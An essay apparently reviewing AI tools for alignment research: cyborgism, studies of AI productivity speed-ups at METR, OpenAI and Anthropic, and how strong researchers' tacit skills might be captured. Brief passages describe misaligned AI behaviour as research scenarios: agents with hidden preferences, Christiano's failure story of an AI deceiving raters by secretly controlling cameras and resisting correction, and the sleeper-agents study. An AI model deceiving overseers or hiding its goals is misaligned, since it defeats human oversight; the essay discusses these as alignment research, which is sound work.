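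Kees and janus preferred cyborgism to autonomous agents for several reasons. A language model makes a poor research assistant because it loses track of what it is doing and has no long-term goals, but fixing these weaknesses also helps to build a dangerous agent. They expected agents to be of little use until the weaknesses were fixed and to become dangerous soon afterwards, leaving only a short time to benefit from them. An agent may also have preferences that influence its reasoning in ways its users cannot see. In cyborgism, the model contributes thoughts, but the person chooses which to pursue based only on their own preferences.

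They admitted that usefulness and agency are hard to separate. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape, but eventually gains more by letting a computer steer it. Similarly, records of how people choose between branches could be used to train a model to make those choices.

Companies have since built agents anyway, and some of those agents do alignment experiments. An alignment researcher who avoids them now does little to delay them, so the first part of the case is much weaker, though the worry about hidden preferences still applies. Cyborgism has also become harder to practise with the strongest models. According to Meridian Labs, many of them no longer let users write the start of the model's reply, which is the closest substitute for steering a base model.

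One critic's most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. One of the proposal's authors agreed that this was important, but asked whether it was more worrying here than in other close collaborations between people and AI. The author said the plan could succeed only if the question of control was answered, because its whole point was to keep the human fully in control, which delegating to agents does not do.

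This reply shows why cyborgism might be safer than delegation, but not that the person stays in control. Someone who picks from ten continuations at every step makes every choice, but only among options the model wrote. After a hundred steps, they may hold a view they would have rejected at the start. Another commenter, who had worked in a similar way, described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned about lost sleep. janus answered that seeing many continuations side by side helps, because it makes it obvious how arbitrary each one is.

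There is little evidence that cyborgism speeds up research. After about six months of intensive work with GPT-3, janus reported that the model had been too weak to help much directly with alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of language models. This is one person's experience, and stronger models might help more.

Wentworth's objection to brainstorming tools in general was that random ideas are not scarce. The survey partly supports him. One respondent had far too many ideas to organise, and another thought the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was good. Other sciences have a similar problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, a tool that generates more will add to the backlog.

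The reply is that unusual suggestions widen a person's search, so a generated idea can be wrong and still useful if it sends the researcher somewhere they would not have looked. That is plausible, and it resembles what some survey respondents valued in conversation, where ideas change form unpredictably. But it requires unusual suggestions, and ordinary assistants may offer conventional ones. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant quoted in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), fears that scientists who get ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey also reported a shift towards safer questions.

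Most scientists seem to use AI more to work on ideas they already have than to find new ones. In Liao and colleagues' study, 68% used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. 智东西 reports that they asked it to improve an existing idea in about 36% of their messages about research ideas, and asked for help with a specific question in about 35%. They asked it to propose the question in only about 23%.

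For conceptual alignment research, asking a model for objections is probably more useful than asking it for ideas. For example, a researcher who has drafted a definition of deception can ask for twenty counterexamples. Most will be poor, but a person can reject a bad one in seconds, and a single good one can expose a flaw before anybody builds a benchmark on the definition. Similarly, one survey respondent wanted a tool that expands outlines into full posts to develop an argument until people can see whether it works, not just fill the gaps as convincingly as possible.

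## Measured speed-ups from AI tools

The most careful measurements of AI tools come from programming, where tasks have a fairly clear beginning and end. A few studies cover AI research more broadly. Most of them measure the time people save on single tasks, which by Amdahl's law can differ greatly from the speed-up of research as a whole.

Benchmarks can't replace these studies, because finding out how much AI helps researchers requires watching people work with it. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that most tests of whether agents can improve AI training methods have no human score for comparison, or only a score for people who worked 8 or 40 hours. An agent may also do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve methods that experts have refined for years.

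### The 2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. METR (2026) later summarised the result as a 19% increase in task time with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. That is a task speed-up of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

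Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken 80. One plausible explanation is that prompting a model and waiting for it takes less effort than writing code, and people mistake less effort for less time.

The trial measured time saved on a task. Its main strength is that each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers could not produce the result. Its main weakness is that it tested few developers and, according to the software developer Simon Willison, 56% of them had never used Cursor, the AI code editor that the trial mainly relied on. Willison suspects that people need much more practice with AI tools than they expect before the tools make them faster.

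The slowdown is out of date, because the models of early 2025 could do far less than current agents. The gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they actually were still matters, because most later claims about productivity rely on self-reports. A LessWrong reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, calls the trial the best evidence available on developers' productivity. It also mentions a growing feeling, since the release of much stronger models, that developers are at least 50% faster. That feeling may well be right, but the developers in the trial also felt faster when they were in fact slower.

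### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 and warned against relying on them. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

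The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more decline. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

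Leaving a single task out of a trial can hide a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer held back the tenth task, the trial would show no speed-up.

Unfinished tasks probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the tasks that would take longest, the average time without AI looks shorter than it is. Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers wrote better tests or documentation in one condition than in the other,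 and comparing times doesn't capture that difference.

METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much more. Better tools will make this kind of trial even less reliable, because the developers who benefit most from AI are also the least willing to work without it. METR considered assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

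### What workers report

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give anything up. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. When asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, their median answer was three times. When asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR defined value as whatever the worker, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The lower figures therefore estimate the value of output, while the higher one is closer to time saved on tasks.

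METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher because of Cadillac tasks, but it hadn't expected the answers about value to disagree with each other. One question asked how many months the last month's work would have taken without AI, and another asked what fraction of its value the person would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "about half" to the second, but the answers often didn't match. People may not have had a definite number in mind before they were asked.

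METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible reasons:

- They know about the 2025 trial and correct their estimates for it, which brings them closer to the truth.
- They know about the trial and correct too much.
- They do different kinds of work from the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI helps most.

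METR leans weakly towards the first, which would mean that most of the other respondents overestimated their gains. METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The respondents' answers about the past are another reason for doubt. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down experienced developers in METR's first trial. Both results could be correct, because the two groups did different work and value isn't the same as speed. But the developers in the trial also believed that AI was helping them. For March 2027, the median respondent predicted a gain of 2.5 times.

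The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although many more of its own staff and contacts did. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit from a worker's extra output.

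AI companies have relied on much smaller surveys for important decisions. Anthropic asked fewer than 20 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 and used their answers in a February risk report to help argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and objected to the survey's size, the wording of its questions and its coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but would probably have rejected it on the evidence in the report alone.

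Even an accurate survey of employees wouldn't show how fast the company as a whole is advancing. Anthropic's poll of 130 employees about a later model, Claude Mythos, suggested they were about four times as productive. The company estimated that overall progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. Redwood Research disagrees. It thinks making everyone work 40 times faster would much more than double the pace. With the exponent of 0.55 that Redwood Research uses, the pace would rise about 7.6 times (40^0.55), and a gain of only 3.5 times would be enough to double it. Anthropic and Redwood Research could partly be describing different things, if some of the employees' fourfold gain comes from doing more tasks in parallel rather than doing each task faster.

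### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, a trial can compare a newer model with an older one instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a first attempt. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task of making a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run as fast as possible, and could spend eight hours of their own working time on it.

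People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand. The method also compares the time taken to reach an equally good result, so participants can't look faster by doing worse work.

This is again time saved on a task, but compared with using another AI model rather than no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 didn't help, Fable 5 would make them only 1.8 times as fast.

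The 1.8 figure also depends on how quickly progress slows down. People who optimise a program usually find the big improvements early and then spend hours on small ones. If the Opus group improved very little in its last three hours, a slightly better model could reach the same result much sooner, and 1.8 would reflect only a small difference in quality. METR presents the study as a pilot of the method, and it covers a single task with an obvious score, which few alignment tasks have.

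Another option is to estimate how long the work would take without AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, would give engineers 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI, and compare their times with estimates for an engineer without AI in 2022. Writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might have taken 80 hours. Testing each new model would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. This is cheap enough to repeat often, and nobody has to work without AI. But any error in the estimates makes the result wrong too. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the measured speed-up on that task would be twice the true one.

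### Records from inside AI companies

AI companies can also measure ordinary work, where people choose their own tasks and tools. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents across its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

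None of this measures how much the work was worth. An agent can spend eight hours on something that a person would have finished in one, or that nobody needed. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without better tools. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these counts.

Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. This suggests that agents removed a real delay. However, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, so they gave researchers little help in deciding what to work on.

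OpenAI also used software to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The analysis left out tasks where the outcome was uncertain, which may be reasonable for software but would exclude many of the most important tasks in alignment research.

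OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Researchers also complained about the quality of the agents' work.

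The time an AI agent saves depends on its success rate and on how long people spend checking its work and dealing with failures. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 46%, the average task then takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours of the researcher's time, a speed-up of 1.4. At 23%, the speed-up would be only 1.07. If checking took about 1 hour and 23 minutes, an agent with a 46% success rate would save no time.

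These figures are slightly too pessimistic if failed attempts still contain useful work, but too optimistic if the researcher misses some of the failures. The second problem could be worse for alignment research, since checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion can take nearly as long as running it.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself, though only at that one company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

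METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, within a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in pace, other causes, such as more staff or computing power, would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its earlier level, and AI would have multiplied it by a further 2/1.2, or about 1.7. That 1.7-fold gain is much smaller than the fourfold gain suggested by the poll of Anthropic's employees. One would expect such a gap if each employee produced much more but other steps, such as waiting for computing power, held the company back.

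Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR did publish a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw everything remained quite uncertain.

Redactions in risk reports can change what the public understands about AI speed-ups. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above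 two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

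### Measuring alignment research

None of these studies measures alignment research specifically. OpenAI's figures cover everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and don't separate those who work on alignment. METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns progress on well-specified tasks, which least resemble the hard parts of alignment.

The most relevant evidence comes from METR's studies of its own staff, whose work overlaps with empirical alignment research. They reported the smallest gains in METR's survey. One of METR's four explanations is that its staff do different kinds of work, in which case alignment researchers may also gain less from AI tools. But METR favours another explanation, and one organisation's opinion of its own productivity is weak evidence.

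METR also used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on how much time agents save. The transcripts don't show which tasks staff would have bothered to do without AI. In March, METR (2026) described a role-playing game in which its staff plan their ordinary work with imaginary AIs that succeed half the time at tasks that take humans about 200 hours. When success is hard to verify, a game master decides how well the AIs do. That is sensible for a game, but it makes the results for the most judgement-heavy work depend on what the game master already believes.

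A good study of alignment research would have to cover the steps that depend on research taste, as well as building and running experiments. It could give researchers a week to answer a question such as "Does this lie detector still work when a model misleads people using only true statements?" They would have to make the question precise, choose an experiment and interpret the result. Some participants should get conceptual questions, since tools may help much less with those.

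A study could have each researcher answer one question with current AI tools and another with tools from a year or two earlier, in random order. Participants wouldn't have to give up AI entirely, but the study would measure only the gain over the older tools. To keep people from dropping out, METR suggests making experiments shorter and more intensive, and possibly paying more. Measuring the full effect of AI would still require some volunteers to work without it.

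Tools also change while a study runs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials, and describe shared libraries of standard tasks and fixed versions of the testing software as emerging solutions. Fixed versions would also work for alignment. Standard tasks are riskier, because the tasks easiest to standardise have a clear answer, and a library of them could leave out most of what makes alignment research slow.

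The study wouldn't need to be enormous to find out whether tools make research several times faster. If *s* is the speed-up and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of completion times, the number of independent projects needed in each group is roughly:

projects per group ≈ 15.7 × σ² / (ln *s*)²

Suppose σ, the standard deviation of the natural log of project time, is 1, which means that many projects take two or three times as long as others. A study would then need about 96 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up at the usual 5% significance level, but fewer than ten in each group to detect a fivefold speed-up. Giving each researcher one project with AI tools and one without could reduce the numbers further.

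Judging the results would be harder. Experienced researchers would have to grade the work without knowing which tools produced it. They would need to grade drafts from several points in the week, to see when the group with newer tools matched the other group's final quality. With 30 researchers, two projects each, three drafts per project and three graders per draft, there would be 540 gradings. At an hour each, that is more than 13 weeks of full-time work for one person. The people best able to do the grading are the few whose time the tools are supposed to save.

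The graders would sometimes disagree or be wrong, particularly about conceptual work, so the organisers should publish how often the graders disagreed and ask them again a year later which results turned out to be useful. For empirical projects, the organisers could also repeat the main experiment on a held-out benchmark, which would catch some of the mistakes that graders could miss in a convincing write-up.

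## The tacit skills of strong researchers and how to make them explicit

Existing tools help most with reading, coding and running experiments, and much less with deciding what to study or interpreting results. A tool that sped up those judgments would have to do some of what strong researchers do when they make them, which the researchers often can't explain. This is why Wentworth, in the 2023 essay on weak AI tools, compared building such a tool to training new top scientists.

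### Wentworth's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research on the hard problems of alignment is slow because of decisions such as how to define a concept or which experiment to run. A tool that makes this research five to ten times faster must therefore speed up those decisions.
2. Some scientists make such decisions far better than others. Wentworth's benchmark is people who won a Nobel Prize before the Second World War, who he thinks were probably more than five to ten times as good as most of today's alignment researchers.
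3. Much of their advantage comes from skills that they never put into words.
4. To pass those skills on, somebody has to notice which ones matter, describe them, and get other people or machines to reproduce them.
5. Anyone building such a powerful tool therefore faces most of the same problems as someone trying to produce a thousand scientists of that standard.

Wentworth thought the problem was hard but not hopeless, and was glad for people to try it. He doubted that tools alone could close most of the gap between ordinary researchers and the best ones.

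Whether the first step applies depends on what slows a researcher down. It fits Wentworth's work, but the survey respondent who spent half their time programming would gain a lot from a better coding agent. Perez, the Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the guide to running experiments, thinks some promising lines of alignment research already exist and mainly lack people to carry them out. If so, fast, competent execution could double the amount of good work on them, even if nobody's judgement improved.

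The comparison with Nobel winners is also uncertain, because some of them may have been lucky or worked at a time when many discoveries were within reach. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects* (Perez, Sleight and Balesni), Perez described such a time in alignment. When GPT-3 was new, few alignment researchers studied language models, and a day or two of opportunistic experiments could start a new line of work. Someone active then would look more productive than an equally skilled person today. The size of the gap is also a guess. The forecast *AI 2027* assumed that the best researchers at a leading AI company had only about three times the research taste of the median researcher there. If so, giving everyone the taste of their best colleague would not make research five times faster.

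Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* also supports the idea that people can learn these skills. He estimates that most people can get good at the skills he looks for with 6 to 18 months of practice, and recalls still being bad at some of them six months into his career. However, he mostly looks for skill at carrying out experiments, which people can practise every day.

### Whether a tool has to copy the skill

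The fourth step is the weakest, because a tool can replace a skill without reproducing it. A pocket calculator, for example, uses none of the tricks of people who are good at mental arithmetic.

Something similar may be possible for part of defining concepts. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought that finding the right definition depends partly on knowing what mathematics already exists, which takes years to learn. The commenter recalled that researchers working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, had reinvented some mathematics that already existed in another field. Another commenter replied that infra-Bayesianism is much more general than that field's theory, but agreed that the literature contains a lot of the mathematics alignment researchers need. If a search tool could find that mathematics, it would save them years of study without having to imitate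 a mathematician's memory.

Trying many ideas can also replace choosing well. In its April study, Anthropic gave each of its automated researchers a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point. For example, it suggested interpretability tools to one and reweighting the training data to another. The agents then proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings. Nobody taught them how an expert picks experiments, because they could use a single score to see which ideas worked.

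A definition of deception has no such score. Wentworth noted that he can use a theorem prover to find out that a definition won't support the proof he wants, but not how close the definition comes. For problems like this, somebody still has to work out what a good researcher checks for, even if the tool then checks for it in a different way. Developers might avoid that work by training a model on records of good decisions, but they would still need to know which decisions were good.

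### Which tacit knowledge people can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later argued that the term covered several different things. His 2010 book, which Amidon (2022) reviews in *Troubling the Tacit*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

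Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or need an object in front of them to explain it. They may wrongly assume that the other person already knows it, or not realise that it matters. One example comes from Collins's research on physicists trying to reproduce Russian measurements of sapphire. The method required a greased thread, and a Russian physicist greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A group in Glasgow copied the method, found that it worked only with some people's skin, and began noting in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

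Collins suggested that scientific papers should report how hard a result was to obtain, including how many months it took and how many attempts failed. Alignment papers could do the same. If a method for reducing sycophancy worked only on the fortieth training run, other groups trying it should know that failing five times is normal.

Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. An engineer can write down the physics of balance and use it to build a robot that rides, but a child can't learn to ride from the equations. People learn such skills through practice and demonstration. They matter in a chemistry laboratory, but little in research done at a computer.

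Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group. In Collins's example of driving, changing gear is much the same in every country, but the unwritten rules for dealing with other drivers differ. Researchers similarly learn which results their colleagues find convincing and which problems those colleagues have quietly given up on. People can describe some of this, but a newcomer would still struggle to apply the description to a new case, and the description goes out of date as the group changes.

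Interviews and written guides therefore work best for relational knowledge. *Taste = saying things that are obvious* (Africa, 2026) gives an example. Geoffrey Irving, a senior alignment researcher, repeatedly told Africa that his own suggestions were nothing special and just seemed obvious to him. On one project about whether models can tell that they are being tested, Irving suggested replaying data from real use, which takes few resources. Africa and a colleague considered the idea but first tried comparing pairs of transcripts, and found a few months later that replaying the data worked very well. On another project, Irving advised them to map out the possible designs before picking one. They didn't do so thoroughly, and now have good results that are hard to explain.

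Africa is recalling cases where Irving was right and may have forgotten others where he was wrong. But if Irving's advice is as good as Africa thinks, Irving probably wouldn't list giving it among his skills, because he doesn't think of it as a skill.

### What experts track in their heads

In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022), Wentworth suggested that many unspoken skills involve keeping track of some extra piece of information while working, usually an estimate of something the expert can't directly see. For example, a poker player estimates what cards the opponents hold, and a programmer estimates how long an algorithm will take to run. Observers can't see this tracking, and the expert may not notice it either. Wentworth thought it might account for most of the value of unspoken skills in many fields, but he offered this as a hypothesis, without trying to prove it.

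One such habit is keeping a running example in mind. The physicist Richard Feynman described how, when mathematicians told him the conditions of a new theorem, he imagined an object that met them, such as a ball that turned green and grew hair. If the theorem didn't hold for the ball, he told them it was false. An alignment researcher can test claims about deception the same way, by picturing a model that misleads a user with only true statements.

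Good writers keep track of the reader's state of mind and notice where someone new to the subject would get confused or bored. In alignment research, this skill matters at the last stage of a project, when researchers have to persuade sceptical colleagues.

On difficult problems, experts also track the binding constraint, the requirement that currently rules out the most solutions. Suppose a lie detector must be cheap, work on new models, and not depend on knowing what the model believes. If every design fails the last requirement, making the detector cheaper is a waste of time.

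Another habit is tracking where a claim came from. One contributor to the discussion of *What Are You Tracking in Your Head* reads a paper while guessing what really happened in the experiment, and asks what else could have led the researchers to their conclusion. A second contributor judges how much to trust a step in a mathematical argument partly by how many times they have tried and failed to find a counterexample. Both practices would be useful in alignment research, where a scoring error may produce a convincing chart and a definition that seems sound may fail on an unusual case.

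Turning a vague worry into something precise is harder to describe. *How (not) to choose a research project* recounts three weeks that Garrett, Chu and Johannes spent working with Wentworth in a training programme for alignment researchers. They set out to find a general method for defining concepts that people recognise easily but can't define, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile. Almost anyone can tell whether the cloth is in a pile, but few people could write a rule that gives the right answer every time. The three hoped the same method would work for concepts like agency, which matter to alignment theory.

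### How Christiano and Perez work

Some researchers have described their methods in detail. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who works on the theory of alignment, explained that he alternates between proposing a way to train an AI and inventing a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. In these stories, the AI deliberately deceives people and resists correction. Christiano wants a method that works in the worst case, so he rejects a proposal if he finds a single plausible story of failure, even if the events in it are unlikely.

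For example, developers could train an AI to predict what cameras will show after each possible action, and have people rate the predicted videos. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that secretly gives it control of the cameras, and the fake footage gets higher ratings than any real future would.

Christiano then adds details to a story to see whether it contradicts itself. In one story, an AI predicted everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. Christiano changed the story so that the AI used a simpler model of the world that was still foreign to humans, and the original problem came back.

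He thought there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could invent a plausible failure. Even if he didn't find one, he expected to learn which cases make alignment hard.

A person or a language model could follow this cycle of proposing, attacking and adding detail. The difficult part is judging whether a story is plausible. Christiano admitted that his method was not fully precise and certainly not mechanical.

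In his advice on running experiments with language models, Perez gives rough weights to the qualities of strong collaborators: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly, 20% for steering the project, 5% for clear communication and 5% for everything else. Only half of the 20% is for working out which research directions matter, and the rest is for everyday choices such as what to run next. Perez adjusts the weights for each person's role.

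He recommends first testing an idea in the way that takes the least effort. A researcher who wants a model to write questions for a sycophancy test would start by sending it 10 to 100 messages in an ordinary chat window, improving the instructions after each mistake. Next, the researcher would add a few good examples to the prompt, then as many as will fit, and then have the model write several versions and keep the best. Only after that would the researcher train the model on examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good output, comes last because it takes more time and computing power and needs more complicated code.

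Perez also wants collaborators to propose the next experiment whenever they present a result. They usually know the results best, and colleagues can then comment on their reasoning. Dane Sherburn, whose advice appears in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, checks a proposed project by imagining its possible results and asking whether any of them would change his mind. If none would, the project isn't worth doing.

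The interview showed how much Perez's approach depends on the people around him. Sleight asked whether Perez could start with quick experiments only because he had good intuitions about alignment, which other people might lack. Perez said his intuitions weren't especially strong, but that working at Anthropic, where people are naturally drawn to certain kinds of problems, had helped a lot. He also warned that this approach would probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor could check their direction. In Collins's terms, part of Perez's skill seems to be collective, and someone who only read his rules would miss that part.

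For more conceptual questions, Perez recommends thinking before experimenting. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week deciding what kind of bad behaviour they should try to produce in a model, which partly led to their study of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that safety training sometimes failed to remove.

Researchers disagree about whether Perez's choices are worth copying. One critic thought that starting from whatever seems easy and whatever other people are discussing would produce mediocre projects that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. Anyone who wants to copy the best researchers' skills will face the same problem, because they must first decide who those researchers are.

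Students already learn from these accounts. MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, includes writing by Christiano and Perez in its course readings. Students can easily find the advice, but reading about a method is very different from using it well on a new problem.

### Why research taste is slow to learn

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, defines research taste more broadly than choosing good problems. For Nanda it also includes noticing which odd results deserve attention, designing experiments that separate competing explanations, and recognising which finding is worth telling other people. He thinks talent matters, but that people mostly learn taste. It has four ingredients in his account:

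- Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple.
- A conceptual framework is knowledge of the field that lets a researcher explain such a feeling or overrule it. Someone studying sycophancy needs to know how training on human ratings can reward flattery.
- A view of the big picture includes what people have already tried and which advances would matter most.
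- Conviction keeps a researcher going after failed experiments. It is also risky, because people usually become confident before their intuitions become accurate.

Nanda compares developing intuition to training a neural network, which needs many examples. A researcher may learn within a day whether an experiment was well designed, but can take months to find out whether a whole project was a good idea. Over four years, a researcher who runs one experiment per working day gets about 1,000 lessons in designing experiments, but only eight in choosing projects if each project takes six months. Those eight are also hard to interpret, since a good project can fail through bad luck.

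A mentor can provide many more lessons. Nanda recommends predicting what the mentor will say before asking a question, and finding out why whenever the prediction is wrong. He also repeats the mentor's reasoning in his own words and asks what he has missed. With one such question a week, a student would get about 50 lessons a year instead of two. But the student would be learning the mentor's judgement, including any mistakes in it.

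Nanda also warns that research taste often transfers poorly between fields and can bring bad habits with it. This is a problem for another of Wentworth's suggestions, to study several young sciences that lack agreed methods and build tools for the difficulties they share. Such tools might help with general habits, such as keeping an example in mind, but not with knowing which odd results matter in a language model.

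### Ways to draw skills out

Wentworth's own method is to ask experts what they are tracking in their heads. A student who asked Feynman how he caught mathematicians' mistakes might have learned nothing, because Feynman might have assumed that everyone pictured examples. Asking what he had been tracking during the conversation would have prompted him to describe the ball he was picturing. Wentworth thinks experts can usually answer this question quite easily.

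Several commenters thought this was too optimistic. One compared it to asking a centipede how it walks, and thought Feynman was unusually good at observing his own thinking. Another pointed out that experts have forgotten how much beginners don't know.

Amidon's research on firefighters shows that experts can misremember their own work. He filmed a crew searching a building during training and noticed that they repeatedly stopped for 5 to 30 seconds. The crew couldn't explain the pauses and remembered moving the whole time. When Amidon added the sound to the video, he found that they had stopped every time their commander spoke on the radio. Shown this evidence, the crew explained that they couldn't hear the radio while moving. They had also guessed that the commander wanted to replace them with a fresh team, and had used the first pause to agree on a reply that would reassure him. An interview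 without the recording would have missed this. A researcher could record an afternoon of work and go through it with an interviewer the next day.

Experts can also think aloud while they work. Advanced driving instructors describe every hazard they notice and how it affects their next move, and learners then practise doing the same. In another example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a teacher wrote an essay in front of students on whether today's rock stars are more talented than musicians of the past. The teacher admitted to knowing nothing about modern rock stars, got stuck, and then asked whether "talent" meant musical ability or the ability to entertain. The students saw how the teacher turned a vague question into a usable one, which a finished essay would not have shown them.

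Thinking aloud works less well for specific knowledge that experts apply to familiar tasks. Amidon describes a type of interview that Lee Odell, Dixie Goswami and Anne Herrington developed for this kind of knowledge, in which the interviewer asks people about choices in documents they have written. An interviewer could show an alignment researcher a definition from one of their old documents with one clause changed, and ask whether the new version would still be acceptable. If the researcher rejected it, their reasons would show what the clause was for.

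A research journal takes up less of other people's time. LessWrong's *Research Taste* collection includes a journal that Thomas Kwa published with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and an interview about how Caspar Oesterheld does conceptual research. A journal can show what someone expected before they saw a result, whereas people looking back on a finished project tend to make their decisions seem more sensible than they were. But a journal leaves out anything the writer didn't think worth recording, which is often the most tacit part.

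Apprentices can learn skills that experts never describe. They see which ideas the expert ignores and which results make the expert suspicious, and can ask about each one. But apprenticeship takes a lot of the expert's time, which alignment research lacks.

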